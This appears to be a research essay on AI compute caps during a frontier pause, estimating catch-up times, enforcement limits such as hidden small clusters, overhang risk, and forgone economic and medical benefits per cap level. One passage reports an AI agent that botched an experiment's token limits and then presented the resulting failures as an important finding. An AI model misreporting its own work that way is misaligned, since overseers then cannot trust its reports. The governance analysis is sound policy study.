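The formula follows from the equation that Ho and colleagues use for capability, *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*. Suppose *b*, the quality of methods and data, rises by *r* each year. Models at the cap match the frozen frontier after *t* years, when:

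k × ln(cap) + b + r × t = k × ln(frontier compute) + b

Solving for *t* gives the formula above, with g = e^(r/k). The formula holds only if *k* is the same at every scale, *r* is constant and a single number can describe capability.

Progress would probably slow over time, since copying and distillation would help most in the early years. Suppose efficiency rose 10-fold in the first year, 3-fold in each of the next two, and 1.5-fold a year after that. Models under a 10^24 cap would then need about nine years to match a 10^27 frontier, compared with three if the first year's pace had continued.

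How soon small models catch up also depends on the task. They seemed close to the frontier in August 2026, until Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests that included long projects. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year for exam questions but only 3-fold for long projects, the same models would match the frontier on questions in three years and on projects in more than six.

Small models may never catch up on factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. According to a trend called the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that trend applied to factual knowledge, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on this test. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a gain of 0.13 points, which was not statistically different from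 zero.

Estimates of storage capacity range from two to four bits per parameter, and storing the exact year a museum opened takes about nine bits, even if the model can already predict the rough era. Recall also depends on how often a topic appears in the training text, according to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026).

A mixture-of-experts model could still hold more facts under a compute cap, since Li found that knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones. A developer could train one with a trillion parameters, 10 billion of them active per token, on 16 trillion tokens using 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

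The number of training tokens might then become the main limit, because a model has to be trained on a rare fact many times to memorise it. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Behind a moving frontier, or a frozen one?

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, but they might take longer than that to catch up with a frozen frontier. They have kept pace partly because their developers used more compute each year and could learn from steadily improving closed models, and neither trend would continue under a cap.

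If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and efficiency grows threefold, then the frontier's effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 15-fold a year. A capped model that is a year behind the frozen frontier has to gain that factor of 15 from efficiency alone, which takes about two and a half years.

That is much less than the 6.3 years in the table for a 10^24 cap and a 10^27 frontier. A one-year lag is plausible for models of this size, since benchmarks put them at least ten months behind in early 2026. But if they were only 15 times short in effective compute, they must have got nearly 70 times as much out of each operation as the frontier model did. Distillation could explain part of this advantage. Part of it also probably comes from tests that overstate small models' abilities, so the wait could be anywhere between the two figures,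 or longer for skills that the tests miss.

The frozen models would keep improving too. Their owners could fine-tune them within the post-training limit, connect them to better tools and let them reason for longer. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. MIRI's draft would slow this growth by banning research into more efficient AI chips, but factories could keep making chips with existing designs.

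Better tools would help capped models as well, so they might not change the gap much. Fine-tuning and longer reasoning would widen it if large models gained more from them. If these gains were worth doubling the frozen models' training compute every year, developers whose efficiency tripled each year would narrow the gap by only 1.5-fold a year, and catching up would take 17 years instead of 6.3. The frozen models probably wouldn't keep improving at that rate for so long, because there is a limit to how much a fixed model can learn from further training.

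Capped models would be cheaper to run than frozen frontier models. If a capped model costs a tenth as much to run, users can have it make ten attempts for the price of one by a frozen model. When software can pick out the correct answer, people might prefer the capped model years before it is equally capable.

### Why catching up would undermine the cap

Society loses less from a cap if the models below it improve quickly, but fast improvement also means that someone could train a dangerous model under the cap sooner. The formula also gives the date when this becomes possible, if one replaces the frontier's compute with the compute a dangerous model would need using today's methods.

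Suppose the danger begins at ten times the effective compute of the frozen frontier. With threefold yearly gains, developers could train a dangerous model 2.1 years after they matched the frontier. With tenfold gains, they could do so after one year. A lower cap would delay matching the frontier and reaching the danger level equally, so it wouldn't give people more time with models that are as good as the frontier but still safe.

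Nobody knows whether a factor of ten is right. MIRI thought the frontier models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun saying that they couldn't rule out their models substantially helping novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the frozen frontier models are dangerous, models below the cap will be dangerous too by the time they catch up.

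Governments could keep lowering the cap as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. With tenfold gains each year, it would have to fall that far in two years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to a single H100 in two and a half years at the threefold rate.

Hidden clusters could become hard for inspectors to find much earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible before tracking new chips or monitoring known facilities does. Satellite images can reveal a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that many H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones.

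A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. At half their rated speed, 100 H100s would take about eight months to perform 10^24 operations. If that much computation became enough to train a dangerous model, satellites alone would be little help in detecting the training. Intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests, since they can also use sales records and informants.

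*The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper from August 2026, argues that compute limits would likely become unworkable if algorithmic progress continued unabated. Governments would first have to lower the threshold, then deal with dangerous training on small unmonitored clusters. In the paper's example, enforcement would fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

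One H100 at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in a year. If efficiency improved threefold each year, that would be enough to match today's 10^27 FLOP models in about ten years. It would take under five years at tenfold annual gains and 27 years at 1.5-fold. These are extrapolations rather than forecasts, and the knowledge limits described above apply here too. But slower progress would only postpone the enforcement problem, and it would keep permitted models behind the frontier for longer.

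### What would a research ban cost?

MIRI proposes stopping most of this progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over unmonitored sites. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

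They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. A threshold that fell gradually could come down too late after a discovery like that. Other approaches to AI might need far less compute than current ones, so the ban could extend beyond machine learning.

MIRI expects the approved list for monitored runs to include only methods that existed before the agreement. Regular tests of the resulting models would help reveal any progress made despite the ban, and the technical body could then lower the threshold. MIRI still calls the plan a gamble that existing methods and data cannot produce superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP.

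If the ban worked perfectly, *g* would be 1 and models below the cap would never catch up, so the formula would have no answer. Those models could still make some early gains from distillation and from known methods their developers hadn't yet adopted. If those gains were worth a factor of ten, models under a 10^24 cap would still have 100 times less effective compute than a 10^27 frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that distillation and extra reasoning can also make thresholds less effective, so a ban on new algorithms wouldn't remove the danger entirely.

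A partly successful ban would delay the benefits of progress in the same proportion as the dangers. If it halved the rate of progress, efficiency would triple every two years instead of every year. Governments would have twice as long before dangerous models could be trained under the cap, but users would wait 12.6 years instead of 6.3 for models that matched the frontier.

The draft tries to limit the lost benefits by allowing research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. A company could develop a better method for reading X-rays, but probably not a much more efficient way to train the general assistant that doctors use on their own computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives up beneficial capabilities but don't estimate how much these would be worth.

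It is also unclear how well a ban would work. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would likely need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but warns that researchers could move to uncooperative countries and that states could run secret programmes. A ban on human researchers would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research, which is a serious problem if the frozen models stay in use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Inspectors might therefore need to monitor what people ask the frozen models to do, as well as what new models they train.

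Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how much a research ban would slow the fall in required compute, leaving that to future work. Without an estimate, a government can't tell how long such a ban would keep a given cap effective.

Another approach is to let algorithms improve and rely on monitoring. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, whose rationale was that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to make them dangerous. Developers would then have to make enough progress before unmonitored clusters became dangerous. backslashN fears that this may happen soon, since Anthropic's figures suggest that frontier models need less compute than many people assumed.

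### Would lifting the cap cause a jump?

Some people worry about an overhang, in which progress builds up during a pause and causes a sudden jump in capability when the cap ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this can happen only if developers can catch up with where they would have been without the cap, and either the cap ends suddenly or they evade it.

Efficiency gained below the cap would make the jump larger when the cap is lifted. After five years of threefold annual gains, a developer who repeated a 10^27 FLOP run would have 243 times the effective compute of the frozen frontier. With 1.5-fold annual gains, it would be about eight times. A successful research ban would prevent most of this increase, so it would make lifting the cap safer as well as hold back permitted models.

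Chips could build up as well, because MIRI's draft allows factories to keep making them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be nearly 100 times higher after five years, which would allow much larger training runs as soon as the cap ended. But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for frontier training, and the ban on better chip designs would slow growth further.

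AI Impacts doubts that developers could catch up completely. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the developer had already learned from one of 10^27. AI progress also brings in revenue, data, talented staff and better research tools, which help produce the next model. A pause would weaken these effects. AI Impacts also doesn't expect companies to make much faster progress on algorithms just because they can't train larger models, though that could change if companies expected the cap to last for years.

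A sudden jump would leave less time to study models just below a dangerous level, which is when AI Impacts thinks safety research would be most useful. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end of a cap, such as by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. The increases might have to be small, because after five years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a developer would need only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match a 10^27 frontier. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 would then allow models well beyond that frontier.

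## How much of AI's benefit would each cap level keep?

There still seems to be no careful estimate of how much a frontier pause would reduce economic growth. Guthmann (2026) found no great analysis of the question and asked for an estimate in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 September. The post had no replies three days later.

Guthmann asked how much a hypothetical pause would lower growth in GDP and AI capability over one year, five years or longer. During this pause, anyone could download the weights of the leading closed models, and a team could fine-tune them each year with about 1% of the compute used to train them. Everyone could also keep improving the surrounding software, their workflows and their data centres. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the yearly fine-tuning limit would be about 10^25 FLOP, which is 100 times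 what MIRI's draft would allow for a single fine-tune.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that a pause would lose fairly little of AI's benefit in its first year and a great deal after five or ten years: what buyers pay for the newest models, how much better each generation does real work, and how much existing capability people have yet to use. New training under a 10^24 cap would recover only a small part of the loss.

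### What buyers pay for the newest models

China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. The Chinese companies mostly sell cheaper and somewhat less capable models, so the revenue gap gives a first idea of how much buyers value frontier models. In September, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $40 billion, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. ByteDance led the Chinese group with about $4 billion. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives almost the same figures from the research firm Rhodium Group.

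Usage looks very different on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. At one point in July, the five most popular models there were all Chinese (Fortune, 2026). By the start of November, Chinese models had processed more tokens there than American ones for 27 weeks in a row, according to *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026). OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its data probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

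Data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, show the same split among businesses. 李 reports that open models' share of the tokens businesses use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. If both shares cover the same purchases, the average closed-model token now costs several times as much as the average open-model one:

(96 ÷ 81) ÷ (4 ÷ 19) ≈ 5.6

The same calculation with the earlier shares gives 1.9. Businesses are moving a lot of simple work to open models while paying more for the work they keep on closed ones. Zhang Youyu, a Peking University researcher quoted in the article, says OpenAI and Anthropic handle complicated reasoning while Chinese models do bulk jobs such as collecting information from web pages.

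Capability doesn't explain all of the price difference. China's AI investment is 15–20% of the American level, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), so its companies have fewer chips for serving customers. Some buyers avoid Chinese suppliers for security reasons. Others pay for a finished product, such as Anthropic's coding tool, as much as for the model inside it.

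Open weights also push prices down, because any hosting company can sell the same model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, and 12 competitors were offering it a day later. By mid-September there were 26 competitors, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic had fallen from 88% to 22%. 张 also reports an estimate that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models. The revenue of open-model developers therefore greatly understates what their models are worth to users.

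With those warnings, the premium for the frontier is roughly $86 billion a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers would have saved that much, about 82% of $105 billion, if they could have bought the same number of tokens at open-model prices. This is less than 0.1% of world output. Many customers would have been willing to pay more than they did, so the benefit to them is larger than this, but it would have to be more than ten times larger to reach 1% of world output.

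In a pause, customers would keep the models they pay this premium for but miss the next improvement. The best open models are roughly 4 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, so $86 billion is a crude estimate of what a lead of that length is worth per year at the market's current size. But the market is growing very fast. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since releasing its coding tool in May 2025, so the same lead could be worth several times as much in a year or two.

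Part of what the premium buys is also worth less to society than to the buyer. A trading firm may pay a lot for a model slightly better than its rivals' because it can take profits from them. If the pause froze every firm's models, no firm could gain this advantage, and the economy would lose much less than the firms would have paid for it. The same is partly true of cybersecurity, where defenders need better models mainly because attackers have them.

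Models trained below a cap would compete mostly in the low-priced part of the market, but even there the most popular models are large. Moonshot's Kimi models, which are too big for a 10^24 cap, account for 61% of American businesses' spending on open models.

### How much each generation helps with real work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) directly measured how better models affect people's work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI, and paid a bonus for work that experienced professionals graded highly.

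Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. At that rate, having AI at all was worth about as much as seven years of model improvement. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to more training compute and 44% to better methods and data.

A tenfold increase in training compute cut task time by 6.3%. Extending this trend to a frontier model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and assuming that the capped model uses equally good methods, gives a rough comparison of the caps. The last column shows how long better methods alone, which account for 44% of the yearly gain, would take to make up the difference.

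| Cap (FLOP) | Extra time per task compared with the frontier model | Years for better methods to make it up |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 30% | 7.1 |
| 10^24 | 22% | 5.3 |
| 10^25 | 14% | 3.5 |
| 10^26 | 7% | 1.8 |

These waits are close to those implied by training efficiency tripling each year, although the two estimates use completely different data. An earlier experiment with 300 professional translators found a bigger effect of scale. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) found that people worked 12.3% faster with each tenfold increase in model compute. At that rate, a task would take 42% longer with a model under a 10^24 cap than with the frontier model. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones, so they would lose more from having to use a weaker model.

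Merali also used the 2025 results to estimate that continued scaling could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade, or roughly 1.8% a year. On Merali's assumptions, a pause would forgo only part of that gain, because methods would keep improving and people would keep finding uses for existing models. But the experiment tested people using a chatbot for short tasks, with few tools, so we can't infer from it what happens when a model does the whole job.

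Newer models make a much bigger difference there. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so an old model could have achieved part of the increase, but the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is harder to explain by software.

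Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). When Hong tested newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's general capability index. A newer model, or one with a better benchmark score, won't necessarily be better at a buyer's work.

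A score of 65% doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of the labour. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject would have had to notice the problem, find its cause and rerun the experiment.

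The benefit can therefore jump when a model becomes good enough that nobody has to check everything it does. This has already happened with one task. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. If many other tasks are just short of this point, a pause could sacrifice far more benefit than we would expect from Merali's 8% a year, because it would freeze the models shortly before companies could rely on them for those tasks.

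The newest model may add almost nothing for routine work. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) tested both models on 47 jobs in ordinary office software such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. Fable 5 completed all 47, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed 45. The test is small and comes from a company that sells connections between AI agents and such software. Still, a business that mostly needs these jobs done would have little reason to wait for a better model, or to want a new one trained under a cap, since GLM-5.2 already exists.

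### How much existing capability is still unused?

Freezing today's models would sacrifice little benefit for a while if businesses need years to make full use of them, and there are signs that they do. In Merali's 2025 experiment, newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them didn't produce better work than people using older models. Many participants apparently stopped once the result was good enough, leaving some of the models' ability unused.

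Use is also very concentrated. SemiAnalysis, a research company, estimates that coding accounts for more than 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. At current revenue, that leaves about $30 billion a year from all other uses, including law, medicine, education and administration. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid for it in 2025.

Another possible explanation for these figures is that lawyers and administrators don't pay much for AI because it isn't yet good enough at their work. Hong and colleagues favour this view, and Merali's results partly support it: AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed several steps with other software. A company can't reorganise itself around a model until the model is reliable enough.

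Both explanations are probably right for different jobs, and the balance between them greatly affects how much output a pause would lose. Suppose that frozen models could add 10% to a country's output if everyone used them fully. People have achieved a fifth of that gain so far, and each year they achieve another 12% of the possible total. Without a pause, new models would also add two percentage points to the possible gain every year. These numbers are invented to show how the lost output would change over time.

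| Years from now | Share of possible gain achieved | Added output, frozen models | Added output, no pause | Cost of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.6% of output |
| 5 | 80% | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

In the first year, most of the growth in AI's benefit comes from wider use, which a pause wouldn't stop. By the tenth year, people have already gained all they can from the frozen models, and the loss from the pause is large. The later losses would be much larger still if AI research were to accelerate without a pause. If most of today's unused capability turned out to be too unreliable to use, the losses would appear sooner.

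New models trained under a cap could help in both periods. At first, they would speed up AI's spread by making it cheaper or more private for some users. Later, they might surpass the frozen models and add to the possible gain, though surpassing them could take more than six years under a 10^24 cap.

### Which benefits need the frontier?

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. A small general model couldn't have done this, and its low price per attempt doesn't help if every attempt fails. Long autonomous projects also need a more capable model, because small errors add up over many steps.

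The frozen models would keep these abilities during a pause, so mathematicians could still give them new problems and engineers could still give them long projects. They would lose help with work just beyond those models' abilities, and a model trained below the cap couldn't provide it until it had overtaken the frozen ones. Mathematics is a partial exception. Software can check a formal proof, so a developer could train a small model only to prove theorems and let it make a very large number of attempts.

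SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark around the work for which it expects frontier models to matter most. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) list chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, materials science, software engineering and AI research among these fields. They leave out government and real estate, and say that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. This is a judgement industry analysts made when choosing what to test, but it fits the spending data, in which simple work is moving to cheaper models.

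Work that doesn't need a frontier model includes sorting documents, extracting facts from forms, translating routine text, and updating records in office software. Existing open models already do much of it well, and new, smaller ones could do it more cheaply.

People would still benefit a lot from AI if the frontier were frozen at its current level. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, and points out that most jobs involve more than using a computer.

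### Could a pause speed up useful AI?

*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) argues that a well-designed pause might even speed up other technology for a while. AI companies now put enormous amounts of money and computing power into models that can do AI research. If a pause banned only that work, they could use those resources for biology or materials science instead. The essay estimates that devoting a frontier model's entire compute and data budget to biology would make it 10 to 100 times better at biology, because skills learned in one field don't transfer very well to others.

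The essay gives no experiment to support that factor, and a strict cap would rule out its example of a model with a frontier budget. Such a model would use far more than 10^24 FLOP, so it would need a special exemption under MIRI's draft. Suppose specialising is equivalent to having 100 times more compute. A biology model trained at the 10^24 limit would then be comparable to a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP, still a tenth of a 10^27 frontier budget. With a 10^25 cap, it would match the frontier. This favours a higher cap for specialised models, if inspectors can tell which ones are specialised.

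The essay concedes that this would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to examine the data and practice tasks in every large training run. Companies could also claim that tasks from AI research helped their models with biology. And they might buy fewer chips instead of moving their resources into medicine.

Some industry leaders also think that slower progress would leave plenty of benefit. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow frontier development, which might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and said that progress would still seem fast. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more sceptical in the same report but wanted companies to spread AI's existing benefits more widely. Amodei's remark is weaker evidence about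 a hard cap that lasts for many years, because he was describing slower progress.

### The cost of waiting for better medicine

The strongest argument against a long pause is that the biggest benefits may come from AI beyond today's frontier. Better AI might find treatments for cancer or ageing, and people would die waiting for them. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If a treatment could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a pause that delayed it by two years would lead to about two million preventable deaths.

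Revenue and tests on office work can't measure the value of discoveries that better AI might make. Revenue doesn't include sales of cures that don't exist yet, and we learn very little about drug discovery from a worker finishing a report 8% faster. An estimate based only on current uses will therefore be too low if those discoveries would be large.

How much a pause would delay treatments depends on what is holding them back. If the missing step is a scientific idea that only a more capable model would find, a two-year pause could delay the treatment by two years. But suppose hospitals can test 50 drugs a year and already have 200 waiting. A model that proposed 100 more wouldn't speed up the next treatment unless its candidates were better than those already waiting, or it also helped run the trials. Most specialised biology models would fit under a 10^24 cap, so developers could keep improving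 the search for candidates. They would have more trouble replacing the general agents that plan the work and interpret the results.

Someone who thinks the next models could kill everyone will accept a large delay to avoid building them. But *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* notes that a person who cares only about their own survival should tolerate more danger from AI as they get older, because they have less time to wait for treatments. The size of the medical benefit matters to both people, but it doesn't determine how much risk to take.

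### Why bother training small models if better ones remain?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think training below the cap is nearly worthless. People would have the frozen frontier models for hard tasks and existing open models for easy ones, so a new small model would have to be useful for something in between. This objection is convincing for general chatbots in the first year or two, especially under a cap of 10^23 or 10^24.

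It is weaker for scientific models, which do things that no chatbot can, and for fine-tunes that use data that was not used to train the frozen models. It also weakens as the pause goes on. Frozen models would have no information about new laws, software or medical guidelines unless users gave them documents or developers trained them further, while small models would keep getting better and cheaper.

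Guthmann's assumption about open weights makes a big difference. If a frozen frontier model became free to download, hospitals and governments with enough hardware could run it themselves and would need new small models much less. Prices would probably fall too, as they did when dozens of companies began hosting GLM-5.3 Flash. Releasing one frozen frontier model might do more for access and privacy than years of training under a 10^24 cap. But it would also let anyone remove the model's safeguards, which is a serious objection if the model is good at hacking or biology.

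### Estimates for each cap

One can roughly compare the caps by asking how much of the frontier's progress they would still allow. Suppose the frozen frontier took 10^27 FLOP and training efficiency triples every year. Without a pause, the frontier's effective compute would keep growing about 15-fold a year, or about 760,000-fold in five years. Under a 10^26 cap, efficiency would still grow 243-fold, but from a starting point ten times lower. The best new models would end up with 24 times the effective compute of the frozen frontier. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the share of the advance that remains is:

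ln(24.3) ÷ ln(760,000) ≈ 24%

A 10^25 cap would keep 7% of the benefit, and the two lower caps would keep none because their models would still be behind the frozen frontier. With tenfold efficiency gains, the four caps would keep 12%, 24%, 35% and 47%, from lowest to highest. With 1.5-fold gains, none of them would keep any. At all of these rates, models trained under the caps would not pass the frozen frontier in the first year.

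The calculation leaves out cheaper, more private and more specialised models, which would be useful even before they outperformed other models. The percentages below therefore include some benefit from those models, but give little weight to five straight years of tenfold gains. They are judgements, and someone who expected better general models to produce large medical discoveries would choose lower percentages. Each row assumes that research into better methods continues and that developers may fine-tune frozen models with up to 10^23 FLOP. A successful ban on that research would move every estimate towards the bottom of its range.

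| Cap (FLOP) | What new training would add in the first year | What it would add by the fifth year | Share of the five-year gain from unrestricted training (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Fine-tunes for narrow jobs; small scientific models; slightly better models for phones and laptops | Much better small models, but probably nothing general that beats the frozen frontier | 2–10% |
| 10^24 | The same, plus nearly all current kinds of scientific model and better general models for a single chip | Cheap models that replace frozen ones for many routine tasks; possibly a match for them on some work that software can check | 5–20% |
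| 10^25 | Replacements for many large open models; the biggest biology models | General models about level with the frozen frontier, at a lower price | 10–30% |
| 10^26 | Strong general models that compete with frozen closed ones on price and in some specialist fields | General models clearly beyond the frozen frontier, including for some long projects | 20–50% |
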